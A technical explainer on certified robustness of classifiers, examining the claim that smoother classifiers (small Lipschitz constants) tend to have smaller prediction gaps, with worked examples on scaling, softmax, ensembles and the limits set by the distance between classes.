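# Why smooth classifiers tend to have small prediction gaps, and what this means for certified robustness

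## How a prediction gap and a Lipschitz constant give a robustness guarantee

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. It is certifiably robust at an input if a mathematical proof shows that its prediction stays the same whenever the input moves by less than a stated distance. A widely used proof of this kind calculates the distance from the prediction gap, which is the score of the top class minus the score of the runner-up, and the Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. The guaranteed distance is the gap divided by a small multiple of the constant, so a larger gap or a smaller constant increases it.

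However, smooth classifiers, meaning those with a small Lipschitz constant, usually also have small prediction gaps, which offset part of the robustness that smoothness adds. *Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) presents this as a general claim in a short paragraph of discussion. How much a designer can gain from smoother classifiers, or from combining several of them, depends on how far the claim holds and on what causes it.

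### Perturbations, scores and margins

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. For many trained networks, a change too small to see on a screen can flip the predicted class. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the discovery to independent work by Biggio and colleagues, on support vector machines and neural networks, and by Szegedy and colleagues, on deep image classifiers. Researchers responded with defences that they tested against known attacks, but stronger attacks then broke many of these defences. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives an example from 2018, when Athalye and colleagues reported that many of the defences in papers recently accepted by a leading conference did not protect their networks adequately. A certificate avoids this cycle because it covers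 every perturbation up to a given size, including those nobody has tried.

Unless stated otherwise, the size of a perturbation δ means its l2 norm, ‖δ‖, which is the usual choice. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input number. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step on the usual eight-bit scale, gives a perturbation of size √3072/255 ≈ 0.22. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1.

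Given an input x, the classifier computes one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and predicts the class c with the highest score. The scores may be logits (the unbounded outputs of a network's last layer), probabilities, or shares of a vote. Two differences between scores matter in what follows:

- The prediction gap is f_c(x) minus the highest other score. It is never negative, and computing it does not require the correct answer.
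- The signed margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. It equals the gap when the prediction is right and is negative when the prediction is wrong.

Papers often use the word "margin" whether they define it with the correct class or the predicted class. Tsuzuku and colleagues, for example, define their "prediction margin" with the correct class.

A function h is L-Lipschitz if |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. For example, the Lipschitz constant of h(x) = 3x is its slope, 3. For a differentiable function of many variables, the constant is the greatest length of its gradient. If the function outputs a vector, such as a vector of scores, the left-hand side becomes the length of the change in that vector.

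"Smooth" has three meanings in this literature. It can mean that the Lipschitz constant is small, which is the sense used here. It can mean that the curvature is small, so the slope changes slowly even where it is steep. It can also mean that a classifier's output is an average over many noisy copies of the input, as in randomized smoothing.

### The certificate and its proof

Let the gap constant M be a number such that the difference between any two class scores is M-Lipschitz. Let x be an input with predicted class c and prediction gap g, and let δ be any perturbation.

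1. For every rival class j, f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≥ g, because the runner-up is the rival with the highest score.
2. Moving from x to x + δ lowers this difference by at most M·‖δ‖, by the definition of M.
3. So f_c(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) ≥ g − M·‖δ‖, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < g/M, and c remains the prediction.

The distance g/M is the certified radius. The proof does not depend on how an attacker chooses δ, so it also applies to sensor noise or any other disturbance of the same size.

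A slightly stronger version keeps a separate constant for each pair of classes. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a check that the top class's score exceeds each rival's by more than that pair's constant times the distance. The rival that limits the radius need not be the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 0.6 with a pair constant of 1.2, and a third class trails by 0.8 with a pair constant of 2, the runner-up alone would allow a radius of 0.5, but the third class limits it to 0.4.

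*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs. It uses a local constant, which is the greatest length of the difference between the two scores' gradients inside a ball of radius R around x. Dividing the gap by this constant gives a guaranteed radius, capped at R because the constant holds only inside the ball. They then choose R to make the guaranteed radius as large as possible. For a linear classifier the bound is exact, meaning that some perturbation of that size reaches the decision boundary.

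They preferred a local constant because, they argue, an ideal robust classifier's output would barely change within large regions and would change sharply between them. A global constant reflects only the sharp transitions, so it gives too weak a guarantee everywhere else. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the bounds they obtained from global constants for the individual scores. This matters for the claim under study because a classifier can have a large global constant and still be very flat around most of its inputs.

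### Why papers divide by 2L or √2·L

Papers usually start from a Lipschitz constant L for the scores rather than from M, and the factor in front of L depends on exactly what L describes.

If each class score is L-Lipschitz, a perturbation δ can lower the top score by at most L·‖δ‖ and raise a rival score by at most L·‖δ‖. The difference between them therefore shrinks by at most 2L·‖δ‖, so M is at most 2L. Petrov and colleagues use this form. When the two classes have different constants, the sum of those constants replaces 2L.

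If instead the whole score vector is L-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, the changes in the two scores are bounded jointly. Let a be the fall in the top score and b the rise in the rival score. Then a² + b² is at most (L·‖δ‖)², so a + b is largest when a and b are equal, at √2·L·‖δ‖. M is therefore at most √2·L. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the certificate in this form, which has become standard for networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit.

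Suppose the score vector has Lipschitz constant L = 1 and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.4. The gap is 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42. If we had only the weaker information that each score is 1-Lipschitz on its own, we would have to divide the gap by 2 and could certify a radius of only 0.30. Dividing by √2 would be wrong in that case, because one score could rise at the maximum rate while the other fell at the maximum rate.

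The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) covers both factors with one formula. It measures inputs and scores in a p-norm, which adds up the absolute changes when p = 1, is the l2 norm when p = 2, and takes the largest single change when p = ∞. The radius is the gap divided by 2^(1−1/p)·L, so L is multiplied by 1, √2 or 2 in the three cases. The p = ∞ case matches the reasoning about separate scores, because a limit on the largest change in any score is a limit on each of them.

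Both 2L and √2·L are upper bounds on M, and sometimes very loose ones. Petrov and colleagues construct a two-class example with a single input variable. Up to x = 3 the scores rise with slopes 0.1 and 0.3, and beyond it with slopes 1.1 and 1.3. At x = 2 the scores are 0.9 and 0.7, so the gap is 0.2. Adding each score's largest slope gives a bound of 2.4 on M and a radius of about 0.08. But both slopes increase by the same amount at x = 3, so the difference between the scores has a slope of 0.2 everywhere. The true M is therefore 0.2 and the radius is 1. This radius is exact because the scores cross at x = 3. Which of two classifiers counts as "smoother" can therefore depend on whether one compares L or M, and only M enters the guarantee directly.

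### Finding the constant

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an easily computed upper bound, because the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants. This bound can be much larger than the true constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their bound with the steepest slope they could find in a small network. The bound was about 40 times larger than that slope in an ordinary version of the network, but only 1.4 times larger in a version they had trained to certify well. The median certified radius was 0.012 for the ordinary version and 1.02 for the second.

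Much of the later work therefore builds networks whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by design. Layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector they multiply, make the product bound tight. Until recently, most such networks had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These networks improved on the certified accuracy of earlier Lipschitz-limited models by up to 8% at a radius of 1.

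Brau and colleagues illustrate why neither quantity is enough by itself. They plotted the margins of a standard network, ResNet-56, and a network with L = 1 around one CIFAR-10 image. The standard network had a margin of 10.2 at the image and lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. The other network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34. The standard network's margin was thirty times larger, but it fell at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, while the other network's margin can fall by at most 1.41 per unit.

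### From one input to a test set

Researchers summarise a classifier's robustness by its certified accuracy, or certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a chosen value. At radius zero, this is ordinary accuracy. Suppose four test images have signed margins of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.6, and the score vector has L = 1. Three of the margins are positive, so ordinary accuracy is 75%. A radius of 0.25 requires a margin of at least 0.25 × √2 ≈ 0.35, which only the first two images reach, so certified accuracy at that radius is 50%. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because the third image may be safe at 0.25 even though its margin is too small to certify it.

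The fourth image has a gap of 0.6 and a certified radius of 0.42, the same as in the worked example above, but its prediction is wrong. A certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood, and certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer when the model is used. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions, and the signed margin is better to average over a test set.

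The proof above assumes exact real numbers, but deployed networks round their results at every step, so a certificate can be wrong in practice. Murray tested a formally verified certifier on three ordinarily trained image models and found false certificates only for perturbations between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. Someone who controls the weights can cause failures at much larger perturbations. Murray added large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic to a handwritten-digit classifier, which made rounding errors about a million times larger but barely changed test accuracy. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, although for 24 of those an image within that distance received a different prediction. For ordinary models the real-number proof remains a good guide, and the relation between gaps and smoothness does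 not depend on rounding.

### The claim that smoother classifiers have smaller gaps

A wider prediction gap and a lower Lipschitz constant would together give a stronger guarantee, and Hein and Andriushchenko aimed for both. They observed that the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, already pushes the scores of different classes apart, and they added a penalty on the slope of the score differences. On their test problems, the guarantees improved with little or no loss of prediction performance.

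Tsuzuku and colleagues noticed a limit to their training method, which requires the correct class to win by at least √2·L times a distance that the user sets. If that distance is extremely large, a constant function becomes an optimal solution. They describe their method as an interpolation between a function that is highly expressive but not at all smooth and constant functions that are robust and smooth. In their experiments on photographs of house numbers, accuracy on clean images was 98.3% for a standard network and 96.4% for their method, which gave certified radii above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. After they changed some layers and set the required distance to 0.1, the median radius rose above 0.08 and accuracy fell to 86%. These figures measure accuracy rather than the prediction gap, so they support the idea of a tension but don't measure it in the form that Petrov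 and colleagues later gave it.

That form comes from a paper on ensembles, classifiers made by combining several others. Petrov and colleagues derived limits on how much an ensemble can add to its members' certificates, treating the gap and the slope of the scores as independent tools. They withdrew that assumption in the discussion, where they wrote that smoothness and large gaps are both desirable but limit each other: "The smoother a classifier is, the lower its prediction gaps are likely to be." They concluded that the gains from ensembles are probably even smaller than their bounds allow.

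The paper contains no derivation of the claim, and the only supporting evidence is slight, consisting of average gaps reported alongside experiments on ensembles. The classifiers were CIFAR-10 networks smoothed by averaging over Gaussian noise, with one network at each of three noise levels. At noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the average gap over 1,000 test images was 0.76, 0.62 and 0.46. The gap therefore fell as smoothing increased, as claimed, but each network was trained separately with the same amount of noise that it later received, so the training changed along with the averaging. The Lipschitz bound for such classifiers is inversely proportional to the noise level, so from the lowest level to the highest it dropped to a quarter of its first value, while the average gap fell by only about 40%. Dividing the gap by the bound shows that the average certified radius more than doubled,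 even though the gap shrank.

Other papers describe a similar tension. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) note in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* that, for a given level of margins, lowering the Lipschitz constant reduces the network's performance, an observation they credit to Béthune and colleagues. Brau and colleagues describe the special training losses for Lipschitz-limited networks as ways of allocating a fixed "margin budget" among inputs. Both descriptions allow for accuracy as a third quantity, which the sentence from Petrov and colleagues does not mention.

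Smoothness alone does not force the prediction gap to be small. A classifier that gives the first class a score of 1 and every other class a score of 0, whatever the input, has a Lipschitz constant of zero, a gap of 1 everywhere, and an unlimited certified radius. With ten equally common classes, it is right one time in ten, and its signed margin averages −0.8. The claim can therefore hold only for classifiers that also separate the classes reasonably well, and the wording "likely to be" has to be read as including that condition.

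Four mechanisms could give smooth classifiers small prediction gaps, and they affect the guarantee differently. The most harmless is output scale, because dividing every score by ten also divides the gap and the Lipschitz constant by ten, which leaves the certified radius unchanged. The distance between classes sets a firmer limit. The difference between two classes' scores must change sign somewhere between their examples, and if its Lipschitz constant is small, it can grow only so much over that distance. Limited capacity and data may keep the gap below even this limit, if the network cannot represent the best smooth function or the training examples do not determine it. Averaging under noise can also shrink the gap, because the vote becomes closer wherever noisy copies of the same input fall on different sides of a decision boundary.

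## When a smaller gap is only a change of scale

A classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so multiplying every score by the same positive number c never changes a prediction. It multiplies both the prediction gap g and the gap constant M by c. If the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.4 and c is 10, they become 20 and 14, and the gap grows from 0.6 to 6. The difference between any two scores also changes ten times as fast when the input moves, so M grows tenfold. The certified radius is then cg/(cM) = g/M, the same as before.

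In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) apply this calculation to temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence by dividing its logits by a number T. The margin and the Lipschitz constant are both divided by T, so the adjustment can correct overconfidence but cannot add robustness. The researchers point out that imposing a smaller constant during training is different because it changes what the network learns.

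A designer can therefore make any classifier smoother, and its gaps smaller, without moving its decision boundary. This fits the wording of the claim by Petrov and colleagues but does not affect robustness. Comparing raw logit gaps between two models mixes this change of scale with any real difference between them.

Much of the difference between two networks' margins can be a harmless difference in scale. At the CIFAR-10 image that Brau and colleagues examined, dividing all of the standard ResNet-56's logits by 30 would make its margin about equal to that of the network with L = 1. The ResNet's prediction would still change at a distance of about 0.07 in the direction they plotted, and it might change sooner in another direction. The L = 1 network has a certified radius of about 0.24, within which its prediction cannot change, so it is certainly the more robust of the two at this image,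 even though its margin is much smaller than the ResNet's original margin.

### How training inflates the scores

Ordinary training produces networks with very different output scales. If each layer of a network multiplies by a weight matrix and then sets negative values to zero, with no added constants, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the scores by c once per layer. Doubling the weights of a ten-layer network therefore makes every score 1,024 times larger. Training with cross-entropy loss encourages this growth because, once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores always reduces the loss further.

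Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, followed this process on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They raised the learning rate as the loss fell, and after 9,000 passes through the data the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. A loss that small requires the correct class to lead by more than 1,800 on every training image. To remove the effect of scale, they took the overall size of the weights to the power of the number of layers and divided the smallest lead by it, which gave only about 0.0012.

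But some of the growth was real. Lyu and Li proved that, for networks of this type, a close approximation to the rescaled margin never falls once the training loss is low enough. In their experiments, the distance from images to the decision boundary also increased with longer training. So a raw margin that grows during training reflects both a larger output scale and a better-placed boundary, and only the better-placed boundary helps robustness.

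### The normalised gap

The normalised gap is the prediction gap divided by the gap constant, g/M. It equals the certified radius, so it is a distance in input space, and one can compare it between models with different output scales. In practice M is usually unknown, so researchers divide by an upper bound on it. Rescaling the outputs still cancels, but a bound that is much looser for one model than for another distorts the comparison. In the small network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, the bound was far looser after ordinary training than after training for certification, so normalising by it makes the ordinarily trained version look worse than it is.

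Normalising margins comes from research on generalisation, which asks why a model that fits its training examples also does well on new ones. Earlier work had used margins to explain this for support vector machines, two-layer networks and boosting, a method that builds a strong classifier from many weak ones. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) extended the approach to deep networks in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. They proved that, for any threshold γ, the error rate on new inputs is very probably at most the sum of two main terms and a small statistical correction. The first term is the share of training examples with a signed margin of γ or less. The second is proportional to R/γ, where R is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and another factor that depends on the weights.

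The ratio R/γ keeps the bound unchanged under rescaling. In the tested network, multiplying the last layer's weights by c multiplies both R and all the margins by c, so the same bound holds with the threshold cγ. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes how, without R, anyone could enlarge the scores, choose a larger γ and push the bound towards zero, even though the classifier would make the same mistakes.

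Bartlett and colleagues also showed the difference in an experiment. They trained the same type of image network on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random labels, which a network can memorise without learning anything useful about new images. The raw margins had similar distributions, but after normalisation the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The Lipschitz constant also kept growing during training after the test error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the growth. Their normalised margins are not certified radii, because the extra factor in R belongs to a bound on test error. The experiment still supports the same warning, since two networks with similar raw margins had learned very different functions.

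### Probabilities and vote shares have a ceiling

Logits can be any size, but probabilities and vote shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the prediction gap cannot exceed 1. Halving all the scores is still harmless, but doubling them is impossible once the top class has more than half of the total. The limit on the gap also means that no certified radius can exceed 1/M, where M is the gap constant. If the probabilities have a gap constant of 4, the radius is at most 0.25, however confident the classifier is.

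Networks usually turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides the results by their sum. If a class c leads a class j by Δ in logits, the ratio of their probabilities is e^Δ, and a little algebra gives

p_c − p_j = (p_c + p_j) · tanh(Δ/2).

Tanh has slope 1 at zero and levels off at 1. A given change in the logits therefore has a large effect on the probabilities near a tie and almost none when one class dominates. With the logits from Brau and colleagues' image, the ResNet-56 has a probability gap above 0.999, although it is more fragile than the network with L = 1, which has a gap of at most 0.17.

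*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is exactly 1/2, whereas many earlier papers had assumed 1. Luo and colleagues prove the same value for the l2 norm. They show that the steepness of softmax equals the largest variance that a list of numbers whose squares sum to 1 can have under the class probabilities. This variance approaches its maximum of 1/2 when two classes share nearly all the probability equally.

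If the logits have Lipschitz constant L, the probabilities have a constant of at most L/2, and the certificate for score vectors gives a radius of √2 times the probability gap, divided by L. The logits give a radius of the logit gap divided by √2·L. The probability radius is never larger than the logit radius, because the tanh formula implies that the probability gap is at most half the logit gap. The two radii are nearly equal when the top two classes are almost tied and share nearly all the probability, and they differ more as the classifier becomes more confident.

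### An example with one input variable

Suppose the input is a single number x, there are two classes, and the difference between their logits is a·x. The decision boundary is at x = 0, so the true distance from x = 0.5 to the boundary is 0.5 for any value of a. At x = 0.5, the logit gap is 0.5a and its Lipschitz constant is a, so the certificate from the logits is exactly 0.5. The probability gap at the same point is tanh(a/4), and its slope is steepest at the boundary, where it equals a/2.

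| Slope of the logit difference (a) | Logit gap | Probability gap | Gap constant for probabilities | Radius from probabilities | Radius from logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.76 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Reducing the slope from 4 to 1 cuts the probability gap by about two thirds and the gap constant by three quarters, so the smoother model has a better certificate despite its smaller gap. It is no more robust, because all four models make the same predictions everywhere. Its certificate is better only because it is closer to the true distance. The certificate divides the gap by the gap's slope at the boundary, where the probabilities change fastest. A steep model's probabilities have already levelled off by x = 0.5, so its certificate underestimates the distance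 by more.

Petrov and colleagues reported falling average gaps for networks smoothed with Gaussian noise. Those scores could not exceed 1, so the fall cannot be just a change of units, as it could be with logits. But a certificate can still grow while the gap on a bounded scale falls.

Taking the difference of the log probabilities recovers the difference of the logits, which restores the radius of 0.5 in every row. Vote shares have no corresponding logits, but Brau and colleagues show that the standard certificate for randomized smoothing works similarly, by stretching the scale of the vote shares near 0 and 1 before taking their difference.

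Probabilities can give a larger certificate than logits. Suppose the logit difference has slope 1 up to a distance of 4 from the boundary and slope 4 beyond that. At x = 0.5 the logit gap is still 0.5. The steep part has no effect on predictions near this input, but it raises the global Lipschitz constant of the logit difference to 4, so the logit certificate falls to 0.125. The probabilities have almost levelled off where the steep part begins, so their constant remains 0.5 and their certificate remains 0.49.

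Delattre and colleagues optimise the conversion from logits to bounded scores. Hardmax, at one extreme, gives the top class 1 and all others 0. It produces the largest possible gap, but the scores jump at the boundary, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant before averaging. Lowering the temperature of softmax brings it closer to hardmax. Delattre and colleagues also let the scores add up to a number r other than 1. Changing r scales the maximum gap and a bound on the slope of the noise-averaged scores by the same factor. Raising r helps only if the logits are large enough for the gap to grow. Otherwise the gap stays the same while the bound on the slope increases.

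*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that, for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some score function with that boundary has a tight Lipschitz certificate. For two classes, Brau and colleagues describe classifiers whose score difference is designed to equal the distance to the boundary. The gap is then the exact robust radius, so a small gap means that the input is close to the boundary.

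### Adding scores from different models

A common factor in the scores cancels within one classifier, but not when an ensemble adds the scores of several. If one member's logits are a hundred times larger than another's, the first member decides almost every prediction. This problem arises in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019), which chooses ensemble weights to maximise a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. Enlarging a member's outputs would raise its bound without making it more robust. The paper therefore divides each member's scores by the average of the part of its bound that does not depend on the perturbation. This brings the members' margins to a similar size, so the remaining differences reflect how sensitive each member is.

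Mixing probabilities keeps one member from overwhelming the rest, because no member can contribute more than its weight. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, use this to combine an accurate but fragile network with a robust one. They give the robust network's probabilities a weight α of at least 1/2 and the fragile network's a weight of 1 − α. In the worst case, the fragile network puts all its probability on a wrong class, which lowers the combined gap by 1 − α. The mixture therefore keeps the robust network's prediction as long as that network's own gap stays above (1 − α)/α. Mixing logits would not limit the fragile network's effect in this way. In their tests on CIFAR-10, mixing probabilities also gave a better balance between accuracy on clean and on attacked images than mixing logits.

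The absolute size of the gap matters in such a mixture. With α = 0.8, the mixture can be certified only where the robust network's gap is above 0.25. If that network has a gap of 0.6 and each of its probabilities has Lipschitz constant 1, its certified radius is 0.30 by itself and (0.6 − 0.25)/2 = 0.175 in the mixture. A much smoother network with a gap of 0.24 and constants of 0.1 has a certified radius of 1.2 by itself, four times the first network's, but it has no certificate in the mixture because its gap is below 0.25.

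## How the distance between classes limits the gap

The distance between two classes limits the prediction gaps of a smooth classifier. This limit depends on the data, unlike a change of output scale. It is the part of Petrov and colleagues' claim that can be proved from first principles.

### Deriving the limit

Take an input x with predicted class c and prediction gap g. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest point on the decision boundary, where c ties with some other class j. The score difference f_c − f_j is zero at that point and at least g at x. It can change by at most M times the distance, so

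g ≤ M·d.

The certified radius g/M never exceeds the true distance d, so the gap g is at most Md. Brau and colleagues point out that, for two classes and M = 1, the score difference underestimates the distance wherever its slope is below 1.

Suppose two inputs x and y are a distance s apart, and the classifier assigns x to class a and y to class b, with a gap of at least g at both inputs.

1. At x, the difference f_a − f_b is at least g.
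2. At y, the same difference is at most −g.
3. Between the two inputs it therefore changes by at least 2g, and it can change by at most M·s.

So if both inputs have a gap of g, then 2g ≤ M·s. With s = 1, M = 0.8 limits g to 0.4, and g = 1 would require M ≥ 2. If the gaps differ, their sum cannot exceed M·s. With M = 0.8 and s = 1, if one input has a gap of 0.7, the other's can be at most 0.1.

Dividing by M shows that the two certified radii add up to at most s for any M, as expected, since regions with different guaranteed predictions cannot overlap.

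The score difference can change unevenly between the two inputs. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes a classifier for two training points that switches abruptly halfway between them. It has no finite Lipschitz constant, but it is flat within s/2 of each point. A local constant like the one Hein and Andriushchenko used could certify almost all of that distance. The limit therefore applies to the global constant, or to a local one that covers the whole path between the inputs.

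### Large margins as small Lipschitz constants

The inequality is older than the research on adversarial examples. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, extended support vector machines to data for which only distances are available, such as the number of edits that turn one string into another. A support vector machine places a flat boundary as far as possible from the training examples of two classes. Their version uses the function f with the smallest Lipschitz constant among functions that are at least 1 on every positive example and at most −1 on every negative one.

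They proved that this constant is at least 2/s, where s is the smallest distance between training examples of different classes. That is the limit 2g ≤ M·s with g = 1. They also gave a function that reaches it:

f(x) = (distance to the nearest negative example − distance to the nearest positive example) / s.

Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so the slope of f is at most 2/s. At a positive example, the distance to the nearest positive example is zero and the distance to the nearest negative example is at least s, so f is at least 1. The sign of f predicts the label of the closest training example, just as the nearest-neighbour classifier does. A classifier can therefore have perfect accuracy on the training set with the smallest Lipschitz constant that the data allow.

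In von Luxburg and Bousquet's theory, every training example lies at least 1/L from the boundary, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, so a smoother function has a larger margin. This result and that of Petrov and colleagues are consistent with the same inequality, though they seem to conflict. Von Luxburg and Bousquet hold the gap at 1 or more and measure the margin as a distance in input space, while Petrov and colleagues compare classifiers whose gaps are free to shrink and measure the gap in units of score.

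Von Luxburg and Bousquet warned that their solution might overfit if it could choose from all Lipschitz functions. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) later presented a faster, approximate algorithm and addressed error on new data, which the original framework had not bounded directly.

### From "smoother" to "smaller gap"

The inequality gives an upper bound on the gap, and a classifier's actual gaps may be well below it. Lowering M forces the gap down only if the scores are bounded, the classes lie close together and the classifier is correct on both sides of the boundary.

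Logits can be rescaled freely, but a gap between probabilities or vote shares can't exceed either 1 or M·s/2. The table shows the largest values that a classifier can reach at both of two inputs a distance of 1 apart.

| Gap constant (M) | Largest gap at both inputs | Largest certified radius at both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

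Reducing M from 10 to 2 can leave the gap unchanged while allowing a radius five times as large. When M falls below 2, the gap must shrink in proportion to M, but the radius can stay at half the distance between the inputs. The smaller gap matters only if it is compared with a fixed number, as in the mixtures that Bai and colleagues studied.

If the nearest inputs from different classes are 10 apart instead of 1, a classifier with M = 0.2 can still have a gap of 1 at all of them. A designer could therefore lower M from 10 to 0.2 without having to reduce the gap. Whether a classifier is smooth enough for the limit to matter depends on the product M·s, not on M alone.

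Suppose the classes are 1 apart, except for one mislabelled training image, which lies 0.01 from an image of its true class. Fitting both labels with a gap of 1 requires M ≥ 200. If M = 0.8, a classifier that fits both labels must have a gap of 0.004 or less on at least one of the two images. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* states that such pairs force any classifier with zero training error to have a large Lipschitz constant nearby, but this holds only if the classifier must also reach some minimum gap.

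A classifier can avoid the problem by not fitting the wrong label. M = 2 is then enough for a gap of 1 at all the other images. At the mislabelled image, the prediction gap is at least 0.98 and the signed margin is −0.98 or lower. So one bad label hardly affects the average prediction gap, unless the training method forces the classifier to fit it.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet allow for this in a second version of their method, which minimises the Lipschitz constant plus a penalty of C times the total amount by which examples miss the required value. Here, that sum is 200 if the classifier fits the bad label and 2 + 1.98C if it ignores it. The method therefore produces the smooth solution whenever C is below 100.

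When two classes overlap, the same input can belong to either, so no classifier can always be right. Suppose each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 for one class and −1 for the other. If both classes are equally common and have a standard deviation of 1, the best boundary is at zero, and it misclassifies 16% of inputs.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived the lowest error that any classifier can achieve on data of this kind when an attacker can move each input. In this example, this error is 31% if the attacker can move inputs by 0.5, and 50%, no better than guessing, if the attacker can move them by 1. The boundary at zero remains optimal in both cases.

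Overlap between the classes can also make scores smooth and gaps small without either causing the other. In this example, the true probabilities of the two classes at x differ by tanh(x), which has a maximum slope of 1 and equals 0.76 at x = 1. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, the difference is tanh(x/4), which has a maximum slope of 0.25 and equals 0.24 at x = 1. A classifier that reports accurate probabilities will therefore be smoother and have smaller gaps on the second problem, because the classes are harder to tell apart. Someone comparing datasets could mistake the smaller gaps for an effect of smoothness.

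### A limit on the average

The need to be right on both sides also limits the average gap. If two classes are equally common, each input of one class can be paired with an input of the other. The signed margins of each pair add up to at most M times the distance between the two inputs, even if the classifier gets one or both wrong. The average signed margin is therefore at most M/2 times the average distance within pairs. The pairing with the shortest average distance gives the tightest limit, and this shortest average is called the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance.

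*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) uses a classical theorem that some function always reaches this limit. It also proves that such a function can be a very poor classifier, even when the classes do not overlap. Its example places one class at 0, 4, 8 and so on along a line, and the other at 3, 7, 11 and so on. The best pairing matches each input of the first class with the input 3 units to its right, so with M = 1 the average signed margin can be as high as 1.5.

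To reach an average signed margin of 1.5, the score difference has to move by 3 in the same direction within every pair. It can move back by only 1 between pairs, so it drifts steadily along the line, and with many pairs the classifier gets little more than half of the inputs right. With 20 inputs in each class, a function that classifies every input correctly can have an average signed margin of at most 0.625, because inputs from neighbouring pairs are only 1 apart. Under a fixed smoothness limit, a larger average margin can therefore reduce accuracy.

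### The signed distance function

For a classifier with two classes, the signed distance function maps each input to its distance from the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Using this function as the score difference leaves every prediction unchanged, and the function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof with two cases.

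- If x and y are on the same side, let z be a boundary point closest to y. The distance from x to the boundary is at most ‖x − z‖, which is at most ‖x − y‖ plus the distance from y to the boundary. The same holds with x and y exchanged, so the two values differ by at most ‖x − y‖.
- If x and y are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary. The distances from x and y to the boundary add up to at most the length of that line, and their sum is the difference between the two signed values.

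Since M is 1, the certified radius g/M equals the true distance everywhere. The earlier example used a logit difference that becomes four times steeper far from the boundary. Replacing it with the signed distance would raise the certified radius at x = 0.5 from 0.125 to 0.5 without changing any predictions.

Béthune and colleagues use the signed distance function to show that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can classify well, contrary to a common belief. They prove that, under a mild technical condition, a function with this constant can produce any decision boundary. If the classes are separated by a positive distance, a network with a constant of 1 can classify them without error. Among classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, the signed distance function of the ideal classifier has the largest certificates.

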